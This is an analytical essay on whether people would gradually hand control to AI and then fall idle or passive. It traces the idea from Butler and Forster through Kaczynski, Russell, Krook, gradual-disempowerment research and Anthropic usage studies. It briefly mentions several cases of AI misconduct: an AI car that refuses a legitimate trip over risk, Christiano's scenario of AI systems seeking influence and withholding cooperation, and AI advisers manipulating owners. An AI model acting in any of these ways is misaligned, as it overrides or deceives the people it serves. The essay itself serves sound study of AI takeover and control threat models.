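# Would people hand control to AI and then do nothing?

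## The argument, its origins and its five premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many decisions that people used to make, such as which road a driver takes, which job applicants a manager sees and how much a bank lends. According to one argument about more advanced systems, people will hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide well and deciding is tiresome. Each transfer will look sensible when it happens. Eventually, so much will depend on the machines that nobody can overrule them in practice, and people will have lost control of their affairs without resisting. Machines will also do most of the work by then, so people will have a great deal of free time but do little with it.

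The argument, which is much older than computers, combines a claim about who ends up with the power to decide with a claim about how people live when nothing demands effort from them. Its main authors have combined the two in quite different ways. Unlike the better-known fear of an AI system that seizes power, the argument does not require a machine to rebel.

### Where the argument comes from

The first well-known version of the argument was a satire by Samuel Butler, an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a traveller visits a hidden country whose people have banned advanced machinery. The oldest part of the book was a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", which *The Press* of Christchurch printed in June 1863. In the novel its idea became "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by a professor of that country. The professor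 argues that machines improve far faster than living things, and that people already spend much of their lives tending them. Machines go from servant to master by steps too small to notice, and by then people cannot simply stop using them, because most would die without them. The professor doesn't expect a revolt, because most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. But the people of the country read the treatise, believe it, and destroy every kind of machine in use for less than 271 years.

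*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) imagines a society that has completed this slide. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, a bath or a conversation. The main character, Vashti, knows several thousand people, gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music, and tells her son Kuno that she hardly has time to visit him. Yet she cannot get a smaller bed, because beds are the same size all over the world. When her music develops a fault, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, then threatens to complain to the Central Committee. She learns that the Central Committee takes no personal complaints and can be reached only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus.

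Forster adds to Butler the idea that nobody is in charge, even at the top. The Central Committee announces changes but does not cause them. Every year, people understand their own duties on the Machine better and their neighbours' duties less. The few people who understood the whole Machine have died, leaving instructions behind. When the Machine decays, people complain about the mouldy fruit and stinking bath water, but eventually stop.

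The people in the story are docile partly because their rulers enforce it. The rulers destroy infants who promise to grow too strong. They refuse Kuno permission to become a father, and when he climbs out to the surface on his own, they threaten him with "Homelessness", which means death in the outer air. The bones of people they expelled after a Great Rebellion lie around the exits. From inside Vashti's room, a society that has killed those who resisted may look the same as one in which nobody wants to resist, but the two imply different predictions about how people would behave.

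Ninety years later the argument reached a new audience through a terrorist's manifesto. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had published the manifesto under duress, to try to end the bombings. Bill Joy, the cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a long passage from it about intelligent machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski only on the following page. Joy (2000) reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy felt he could be the next target. He called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of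 this passage.

Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people and described two possible futures. In the first, machines make their own decisions. He denied that people would choose to hand over power or that machines would take it. Instead, people would let machines decide because machine decisions brought better results, until the system grew too complex for anyone to run and switching it off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite keeps control and everybody else becomes superfluous. If that elite is kind, it looks after everyone's physical needs and sees that each person has a "wholesome hobby". Kaczynski likened such people to domestic animals.

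The hobbies therefore belong to the future in which humans are still in charge. Retellings tend to merge this future with the one in which people drift into dependence on machines, so that people are powerless because machines run everything and idle because nothing is left to do. Kaczynski says nothing about idleness when he describes the drift into dependence, and the people with hobbies are busy.

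Joy described a more general mechanism, in which a series of small, sensible advances can add up to great power and great danger. He also recorded the computer designer Danny Hillis's reply to Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, and he seemed at peace with that. His reply would also fairly describe how people come not to resist.

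Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the human side of the problem its current name, enfeeblement, in *Human Compatible* (2019), meaning that people depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities and autonomy. He has illustrated it with *WALL-E*, the 2008 Pixar film about a spaceship full of passengers who have grown fat and almost immobile. HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) describes the film as Forster's parable with a happy ending. An essay in Confluence, a New York University publication, notes that robots have replaced people in every service job on board, such as taking food orders.

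Russell also offers a cause, which the earlier writers mostly leave out. In an interview about the book, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell estimates that human beings have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and argues that they did it because they had to. Grades, honours and Nobel prizes reward an effort that society needed. Without that need, the habit of learning might decay very rapidly unless people act to preserve it. Russell told CNN (2023) that losing "the incentive to learn" would be another form of catastrophe. Part of Russell's remedy is to design machines that sometimes decline to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

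In this version, idleness leads to the loss of control. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises the worry by asking how children who never expect to need a job will become informed enough to know what they want AI systems to do. The support Russell gives in the interview is thin. It includes Forster's story and children who grow up in the wild and show no scientific curiosity. Such cases suggest that curiosity depends on culture, but they don't show whether a culture of curiosity would die out once people no longer needed it to earn a living.

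In a recent restatement of the argument, *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and argues that people lose their autonomy anyway. Once AI makes better decisions than people do, insisting on one's own choice means choosing a worse result, and Krook thinks people will stop insisting. Krook compares this to conservatorship, the legal arrangement that puts someone who cannot manage their own interests under a guardian. The paper builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Much of Krook's case rests on the value judgment that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy. A reader who cares mainly about how well people's lives go could accept all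 of Krook's forecasts and still welcome being under an AI's guardianship.

### The five premises

Stripped of their stories, these versions draw on five premises:

1. People delegate decisions to AI systems.
2. The delegations add up to a loss of control.
3. The ability to take decisions back fades.
4. People with free time fall idle.
5. People do not resist.

Most of the words in this list have loose everyday meanings, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

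Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or institution used to make, while keeping the power to take it back. A driver who follows a navigation app has delegated the route but can ignore the app at the next junction. Delegation alone is therefore not a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that it is not in itself permanent disempowerment, because people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

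Control is the practical ability to set the aims of a decision, challenge it and reverse it, as opposed to the formal right to do so. For example, a loan officer's contract may allow overruling the credit software, but an officer who has four minutes for each file and must justify every exception in writing has very little control.

People could lose control by drift, in which many separate delegations add up to a loss that nobody chose. A school drifts if each teacher lets software pick the next exercise and, years later, nobody on the staff can explain or change the order in which children learn arithmetic. Deliberate handover is a conscious choice to give AI lasting authority over collective decisions, as when a town council votes to let a system set every future budget and gives up its own right to amend them. AI leaders quarrelled publicly over this idea in 2026, and its critics call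 support for it "handoverism". Kaczynski set deliberate handover aside as something people would not do, and nobody decides on the outcome in Butler or Forster either. Because the older argument is about drift, evidence that people would vote against a deliberate handover does little to answer it.

The premise about taking decisions back covers at least two failures. People may forget how to do a thing, like a pilot who has not landed by hand for years. Or they may remember how but be unable to tolerate the interruption, like a hospital that could draw up its staff rota on paper but would have to close wards while it did so. Both happen in Forster's underground city. Kaczynski stressed dependence, though his passage also describes people becoming incapable of making the decisions intelligently. Sienicki and Sienicki say this step makes the loss permanent, because humanity has then lost both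 meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it.

Leisure is time free from paid work, housework and personal care, however a person spends it. Idleness is free time spent with little effort, purpose or engagement. An evening of choir practice and an evening of short videos that the viewer cannot recall the next morning are both leisure, but only the videos are idleness. Automation could give people more leisure almost by definition, but whether it would make them idle depends on how they spent that time. The economist John Maynard Keynes was already worried about this question in 1930.

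Finally, passivity means not acting to shape or contest decisions that affect oneself. A nurse who works long shifts and coaches a football team on Sundays is still passive in this sense if they never question a roster that wrecks their family's week. Someone who spends most days on the sofa but turns out to help vote down a mayor is not passive. People may be passive because they have not noticed the decision, are content with it, or expect that objecting will be useless or dangerous. Of these reasons, only contentment would give much support to someone defending the outcome.

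The full conclusion needs all five premises, so a critic doesn't have to refute every one, and modest doubts about each accumulate. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). These figures are only an illustration, but they show why each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki also require this of their own chain of events, which runs from a transfer of authority to AI, through the erosion of human agency and the loss of any realistic way to restore it, to permanent disempowerment. Their chain doesn't include idleness, and leaving that premise out of the calculation raises the chance to about 41%, though for the narrower conclusion that people lose control, whether or not they become idle.

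### Busy or idle, in control or not

Idleness and loss of control can each occur without the other. The table sorts four cases by how people spend their private lives and by whether they control collective decisions such as budgets, laws and wars. A person who lets an assistant choose dinner has given up a private decision but may still have a full say in the town's affairs, although Krook places meals and votes on the same slope.

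| | In control of collective decisions | Not in control of collective decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Busy in private life | Residents of a Swiss village who work, sing in a choir and vote on the village budget at an open assembly | An amateur violinist who rehearses four evenings a week in a city whose budget no citizen can influence |
| Idle in private life | An eighteenth-century English landowner who dozes and plays cards all year and still picks the local member of parliament | The passengers in *WALL-E*, who recline in moving chairs while an autopilot decides where the ship goes |

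The violinist example casts doubt only on the premise that people would be idle. The other four premises, about delegation, lost control, fading ability and the absence of resistance, could all be true of that city while the rehearsals went on. The people with hobbies in Kaczynski's second future are also busy but without control. So evidence that people without jobs take up instruments, gardening or the care of grandchildren is good news about how they would live, but we can infer very little from it about whether they would keep control.

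Vashti is harder to classify. She hardly has a free minute, yet Russell sees very little purposeful activity in her world. Anyone who calls her idle is judging the worth of what she does. Any attempt to measure idleness has the same difficulty, because a researcher can count the hours a person spends on lectures more easily than decide whether the lectures matter.

The landowner example raises a different doubt, because it suggests that people with free time could fall idle without losing control. The landowner delegates nearly everything to a steward but can dismiss him. Property and law keep the landowner in charge, and his own diligence has little to do with it. If institutions could do as much for whole populations, then delegating many decisions need not add up to a loss of control, and the ability to take decisions back need not fade. The example is only partly reassuring, since the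 landowner held power partly because most of his neighbours had none, and his steward was not vastly cleverer than he was. Russell's worry, in these terms, is that idle people would not stay in control over the generations, because heirs who have learned nothing cannot tell a good steward from a dishonest one.

Almost the whole argument fails in the Swiss village, where the residents are neither idle nor passive and can still reverse their decisions. The premise that people delegate still holds, since the village may let software plan its snowplough routes and vote next year to get rid of it. So no amount of evidence that people hand decisions to AI systems is enough by itself to distinguish the village from the spaceship.

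All five premises hold on the spaceship for most of the film, but the passengers' idleness may not explain their lack of control. The autopilot is following an old secret order to keep the ship away from Earth, and more energetic passengers would not have known about it either. Nobody on board had needed to decide anything for centuries, yet when the captain finally learns of the order, he struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot off.

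## Why people and firms let AI decide

The first of the five premises is the easiest to believe, because people already delegate many decisions to AI systems. How much further they will go still needs testing, and depends partly on why they delegate. Someone who delegates a decision to save time may take it back when they are less busy, but a firm that delegates to keep up with a competitor may be unable to do so.

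### Four motives

One reason people let AI decide is that it decides better than they do. By 2025, passengers in several American cities could order a driverless taxi from Waymo, whose software makes every decision about speed, braking and lanes. Krook cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. This safety record gives passengers a good reason to leave the driving to the car.

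In other cases the AI may decide no better than a person, but it is faster or cheaper. Programmers now give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that read files, write code and run commands on their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A programmer who insisted on choosing every file and command would lose much of the time the agent saves.

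Deciding can also be tiresome. Krook describes dating-app users who are fed up with judging one profile after another, and notes that Tinder was testing a feature in 2025 that picks matches for them. Coding agents can tire people in a similar way when they ask permission for every step. The software developer Simon Willison calls this "confirmation fatigue" and doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps makes them behave safely. People who hand over decisions for this reason may not care much whether the AI decides well, as long as they no longer have to do it themselves.

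A final reason to delegate to AI is that rivals may already be doing so. According to the same Anthropic study, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. A software firm that bids against teams using agents has a reason to use them too, even if its staff would rather write all the code themselves. The figure doesn't show why programmers used agents, so we can't tell how many felt pushed.

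### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Many people also like making their own decisions, which makes them less willing to let AI decide. Economists measure this preference as a control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to make a decision personally. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) estimated it with a two-player game. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can pass that right to the other, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent, and decides how much effort to buy. Each unit of effort raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The principal sets the lowest effort at which the agent may take over, without knowing how much effort the agent has chosen.

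In one round, the principal earned 220 points if the project succeeded under the principal's preferred version, 190 if it succeeded under the agent's, and 100 if it failed. A principal who kept the decision did best with an effort of 60, which gave a 60% chance of success and cost 36 points, for an average of 136 (100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36). Handing the decision to an agent who put in an effort of 40 would give the principal the same average (100 + 0.4 × 90), with no effort cost. A principal who cared only about average winnings would therefore hand over the decision once the agent's effort reached 40. One who required an effort of 65 would be valuing 136 points with the decision the same as 158.5 without it, a premium of about 17%.

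Principals might also have held out because they disliked risk or cared about the other player. To rule this out, the experimenters later showed them the gambles their choices had created, without mentioning the game, and asked how much guaranteed money each gamble was worth to them. If deciding had no value in itself, the gamble from keeping the project and the gamble from delegating it should have been worth the same. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bartling and colleagues report that principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more on average, so they had been giving up that much to stay in charge. The study had 104 participants in the main sessions and 68 in two control sessions, mostly students in Zurich.

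The premium grew when the experimenters doubled the payoffs, so it was not limited to small stakes. It was also larger when the two players' interests agreed, so simple distrust of the agent does not explain it well. If people feel the same way about software, they would still be somewhat reluctant to hand decisions to an AI system that served their aims perfectly.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, gave participants a simpler choice. Participants looked briefly at quiz questions and estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer each one correctly. They then chose, ten times, whether a $20 prize should depend on their own answer or the partner's. Because participants had already estimated the odds, the experimenters could separate a liking for control from overconfidence. By their own estimates, participants had better odds than their partners in 56.4%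 of the choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

Individual premiums varied widely around the averages. In the 2012 version, Owens and colleagues report that the most common premium was zero, that over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and that some would pay to avoid control. A separate group of 22 people chose without estimating any odds, and they bet on themselves significantly more often. Apparently people are less willing to choose control when they can see what it costs them.

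Suppose a market gardener with a control premium of 10% earns €40,000 a year by choosing what to plant. An AI system that chose the crops would raise this by 5%, to €42,000. The gardener keeps the decision, because making it is worth €4,000 to them and costs only €2,000 in lost income. A later system would raise the income by 30%, to €52,000. Keeping the decision would now cost €12,000, so the gardener gives it up, despite liking the work of choosing as much as before. A neighbour with no premium would have delegated to the first system.

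Both experiments used human partners, and people may feel differently about machines. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who have watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tend to abandon it, even when it beats a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 follow-up by the same researchers, in which people refused far better algorithms unless they could slightly affect the result. In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

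These findings conflict less than you would expect from their names. People who take advice still make the final decision, and in the 2016 experiments, letting people adjust the forecast slightly was enough to win them over. But changing a forecast by a few points doesn't let them set the system's aims or reverse its decisions. A designer who wants people to delegate more may only need to let them make small adjustments.

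Experiments with current chatbots point towards appreciation, at least for advice. In a 2025 experiment co-authored by Krook, lay people could tell a chatbot's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the chatbot's. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, people were willing to rely on a chatbot for property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not for divorce. They seemed to want to make the more personal decisions themselves or leave them to another person.

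### Why a firm may have no premium to spend

An individual who likes making decisions can pay for that preference out of personal income, but a firm pays for it out of profit, which competitors can take away. For example, a courier company might charge €100 for a delivery that costs it €96. AI systems that plan routes and shifts would cut the cost by 5%, to €91.20, but the owner prefers human dispatchers and can afford them. If rivals then adopt the systems and lower their price to €95, they still make €3.80 on each delivery, while the owner must match the price and lose €1 each time. The owner then has no profit left to pay for human decisions, even if they value them as much as before.

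In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to work in general. They expect that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, economically important work could drift away from human values even with a person in every team.

But competition is rarely this strict. Bartling and colleagues mention the planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which would have been the largest ever at the time. It collapsed in 1998 because the top executives could not agree on who would decide what, and went ahead two years later, after one chief executive had retired. They also cite evidence that entrepreneurs accept lower earnings to work for themselves. Executives with comfortable profits or patient owners can evidently give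 up a good deal of profit to keep their authority, so family businesses and monopolies may resist handing decisions to AI for longer than couriers. Public offices have no rivals to undercut them, though they may have budgets to meet.

### What users hand over now

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

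Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that they "don't intervene much more often". Users who approve everything automatically also probably let each turn run longer, which gives them more to object to, so they could interrupt more turns and still stop a smaller share of the agent's actions. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen, and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

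The study's other figures suggest growing trust. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Even so, Anthropic concluded that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle.

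Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude itself made these classifications. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can test what an agent has done and restore an earlier version, so we can infer little from the figures about how a bank or a hospital would supervise an agent.

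The Claude Code study from June 2026 found that, on average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division is compatible with control as long as users can judge the result. People who knew more about a task also delegated more of the work. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice, so people evidently also delegate work they understand.

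Outside work, people sometimes let AI choose the aim as well. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The last category, which they call "action distortion potential", is the closest to delegation. It covers users who largely leave value-laden actions to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking what to write to a romantic partner and sending the answer word for word.

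Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential to distort actions appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But with moderate cases included, the rate for all three kinds together was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health, compared with under 1% in software development. The survey respondents who would not trust a chatbot with a divorce may not be typical of the people who ask one about their relationships.

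Users seemed to like these exchanges. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Some people regretted the outcome and said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". The researchers found clear signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, but they regard this as a lower bound because people who regret following advice may not come back to say so. They also judged each conversation separately, so someone who asks the chatbot for one decision a day, in a new conversation each time, would look much less dependent than they are.

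### From better decisions to no decisions

Krook expects delegation to go much further than this, until it becomes illogical for people to keep making their own decisions. Krook starts from the driving figures, which have already led some people to ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. If AI also becomes better than humans at medicine, law and flying, Krook sees no clear place to draw the line.

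One of Krook's own examples exposes a gap in this reasoning. A self-driving car tasked with preventing harm refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is a rainy Sunday night and the roads are dangerous. The car may well be the better driver, but whether the party is worth the risk also depends on how much the friend matters. A car that counts only injuries gets this wrong, so it isn't the kind of AI that Krook's argument assumes, one that acts in people's best interests. That kind of AI might drive to the party slowly. Krook could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would also weigh friendships better than people do. If so, the owner's only remaining reason to decide would be that making one's own decisions is valuable in itself.

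The experiments suggest that people value control, but only to a limited extent. Owens and colleagues doubt that a person who knowingly gives up money to keep control is worse off in the way that an overconfident person is. Someone who puts a 10% premium on control is therefore acting logically when they turn down a 5% gain to keep it. But the average premiums in the two studies were between 8% and 17%, and Krook is considering machines whose advantage is far greater. Krook also believes that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy, though the forecast would fail if most people agreed.

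Even if an AI makes much better decisions than people do, they may not hand over control if they can't see the difference. Insurers can count collisions, but nobody can observe how a person's marriage or career would have gone on different advice. In the quiz experiment, participants who weren't told the odds held on to control more, and people may likewise keep making their largest personal decisions long after an AI could make them better. But users already ask chatbots to judge their partners without any proof that chatbots do this well. Anxiety or a wish for reassurance may be enough to make them ask. The quality of AI decisions is therefore a poor guide to which ones people will hand over, and forecasts based on it alone could be too high or too low.

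Krook's argument is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Krook expects institutions to favour machine decisions and resist human ones. An insurer, for example, could charge a high price to anyone who still wanted to drive. A keen driver with a premium of 10% would then be in much the same position as the courier company, and might stop driving without believing that the car should decide.

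## How small delegations could add up to a loss of control

A firm that lets AI plan its routes or screen its job applicants usually keeps the right to go back to using people. The second premise is that people can still lose control, because many delegations that each look sensible and reversible can together have an effect that no single firm or person can undo. This can happen only if delegating makes things worse for people who had no part in the decision.

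### A thousand firms

Suppose that 1,000 firms can each gain 5 units by replacing their human managers with an AI system. Each replacement also causes 10 units of harm, spread evenly across all 1,000 firms. The harm might arise because the country has fewer people who earn wages, pay income tax and understand how its businesses work, and so fewer who can hold a supplier or a government to account. A firm that delegates bears only 0.01 units of the harm it causes, so it gains 4.99 overall from delegating, whatever the other firms do. All 1,000 therefore delegate. Each firm gains 5 units but bears 10 units of harm from the 1,000 replacements, which leaves it 5 units worse off than if nobody had delegated.

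Every firm in this example can still rehire its managers, but a firm that did so alone would lose 9.99 instead of 5. The firms need a rule that binds all of them, or a tax of at least 5 on each replacement, and each would do best if the rule applied only to the others.

The outcome depends on the size of the shared cost. If each replacement cost only 3 in total, every firm would still delegate and end up 2 better off. So competition alone doesn't show that delegation ends badly. Someone who believes the second premise has to explain why the shared cost would be large, as Kulveit and colleagues try to do in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

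### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have had to look after people to some extent because they could not run without them. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have leverage because firms and states need their work, taxes or military service. If AI removes that need, Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to count for less as well.

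Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want because workers have wages to spend. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages fall, and firms turn to customers who still have money, such as other firms, governments and the owners of capital. A town might lose its bakery and gain a data centre without anyone having decided that the data centre was more important.

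Culture is a less obvious case. Beliefs and customs have often been cruel, but a belief that led its followers to stop farming or raising children tended to disappear with them. Culture therefore had to keep people alive and productive. Once machines grow the food and write most of the stories, a harmful belief could spread widely without reducing what the society produces. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that are otherwise quite critical of the hypothesis, calls this a great point.

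States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies and uses AI systems for policing and paperwork has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible change, in which politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. The politicians would keep their powers but have little basis of their own for deciding how to use them.

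A loss in one of these areas would speed up losses in the others. People with less income can pay for fewer unions, newspapers and election campaigns, so they have less influence over the law. A government that hears less from them has less reason to tax AI companies on their behalf, which reduces their income further. AI could also give the state more influence over what people believe and make it harder for them to organise. Normally, when one institution fails people, they turn to another, as voters do when they ask the state to break up a monopoly. That remedy stops working if all the institutions become less responsive to people at the same time.

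Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss would be global and permanent. They think it could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes many resources that other users would want. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The argument probably overstates how much a state's treatment of people depends on needing them. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, and treat the dying at great expense. Pensioners vote, and many have working children who would object if the state abandoned them, so we can't infer from this what a state would do if it needed nobody. But it suggests that people of little economic use can still be treated well for a long time, provided they keep some other source of power.

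### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an important forerunner of the hypothesis, gave a different reason for expecting people to lose control of institutions. In it, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that we can measure quickly than goals that we can't. For example, a campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. But trial and error can't help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

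Institutions already rely on measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force, for instance, may aim to reduce reported crime. More powerful optimisation would increasingly improve the figure without preventing crime, such as by suppressing complaints. At first, people would notice and correct the measure. As the systems became more complex, correcting them would become too hard for people, so they would automate that too, using another measurable goal. Eventually, all the systems that were doing well under the existing measures would resist large-scale attempts at repair.

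Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought there might be no single moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong, partly because people would actually be getting richer for a while. He also described a more violent failure, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating during a crisis. The whimper could happen even if no AI system wanted power or acted as if it did.

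In Christiano's whimper scenario, people can also keep a legal right but lose the control that used to come with it. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people have leverage: they bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to build schools, because educated workers pay more tax, while a state that lives on oil can manage with far fewer educated workers. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty, which economists call the resource curse. Drago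 and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on countries that have never had oil.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, for two reasons. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, whereas AI and robots might eventually do all of this. Oil also runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler some reason to develop other industries. They use the same reasoning to answer people who expect some jobs, such as teaching, to survive because parents want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the state would no longer gain anything by paying for the school.

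Oil states have treated their people very differently from one another, and Drago and Laine include Norway among the countries that depend on resource income. They also accept that states have come to care about freedom and education for reasons besides incentives. They mention the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment. They also mention that wealth made help for the poor affordable, and AI should increase that wealth. So even if they are right about the incentives, the result could range from neglect to generosity, depending on what other power people have and how long it lasts. Drago and Laine don't consider the outcome inevitable. They want AI that makes workers more useful, wider ownership of AI, and stronger democratic institutions.

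### When dependence becomes permanent

None of this yet shows that a loss of control would be permanent. A country could depend heavily on AI for twenty years and then vote to change course. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) don't count dependence or a temporary interruption of control as permanent disempowerment. They also don't think people must supervise every action or understand every component to keep meaningful influence.

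Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two easily confused quantities. *H* measures how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. *Q* is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a specified process, such as mass delegation, is under way. The probability of a permanent loss is then 1 − *Q*.

Two imaginary countries show why the difference matters. The first lets AI set nearly all its budgets, so its *H* is 0.2, but it has kept rival systems, trained officials and courts that can suspend the arrangement, so its *Q* is 0.9. The second still decides most things itself, with an *H* of 0.7, but it buys all its systems from one supplier and has closed the offices that used to check them, so its *Q* is 0.4. A survey of who makes decisions today would make the second country look safer, even though its chance of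 a permanent loss is 60% and the first country's is 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such figures and say that *H* has no calibrated scale.

They set a high standard of proof for permanence. Failing to recover control by a particular date would not be enough, because people might recover it later. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss must therefore explain why no realistic way of regaining control would ever work. People who forgot how to do the work, for example, could relearn it. The loss would also have to be large enough to curtail humanity's future, and judging that requires deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

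Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the gradual route shouldn't be dismissed just because it involves no disaster. They split the probability of an existential outcome between outcomes that come with a civilisation-wide catastrophe and outcomes that come without one. Gradual disempowerment belongs to the second group, so an estimate that counts only wars, plagues and machine uprisings implicitly sets the probability of that group to zero.

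### What researchers have observed so far

Researchers have directly observed people and firms delegating decisions, and programmers giving AI agents longer stretches of work. The argument for the later steps toward a loss of control rests mainly on reasoning, historical comparison and models.

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.ai conversations, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, comes closest to measuring a loss of control among individual users. Besides a one-week sample, they looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers don't know whether the models caused the rise. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have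 come to trust the chatbot more.

Even a clear rise would be weak evidence about institutions. Someone can hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values, yet live in a country that ignores them. A person may also lose a skill without losing anything that matters to them, as in the researchers' example of a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

For states, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold if rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue the way resource states rely on oil. By this test, rich countries were a long way from the curse in 2022. The test could also give a false alarm,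 because a government that doesn't need its people's taxes can still answer to its voters, as Norway's does.

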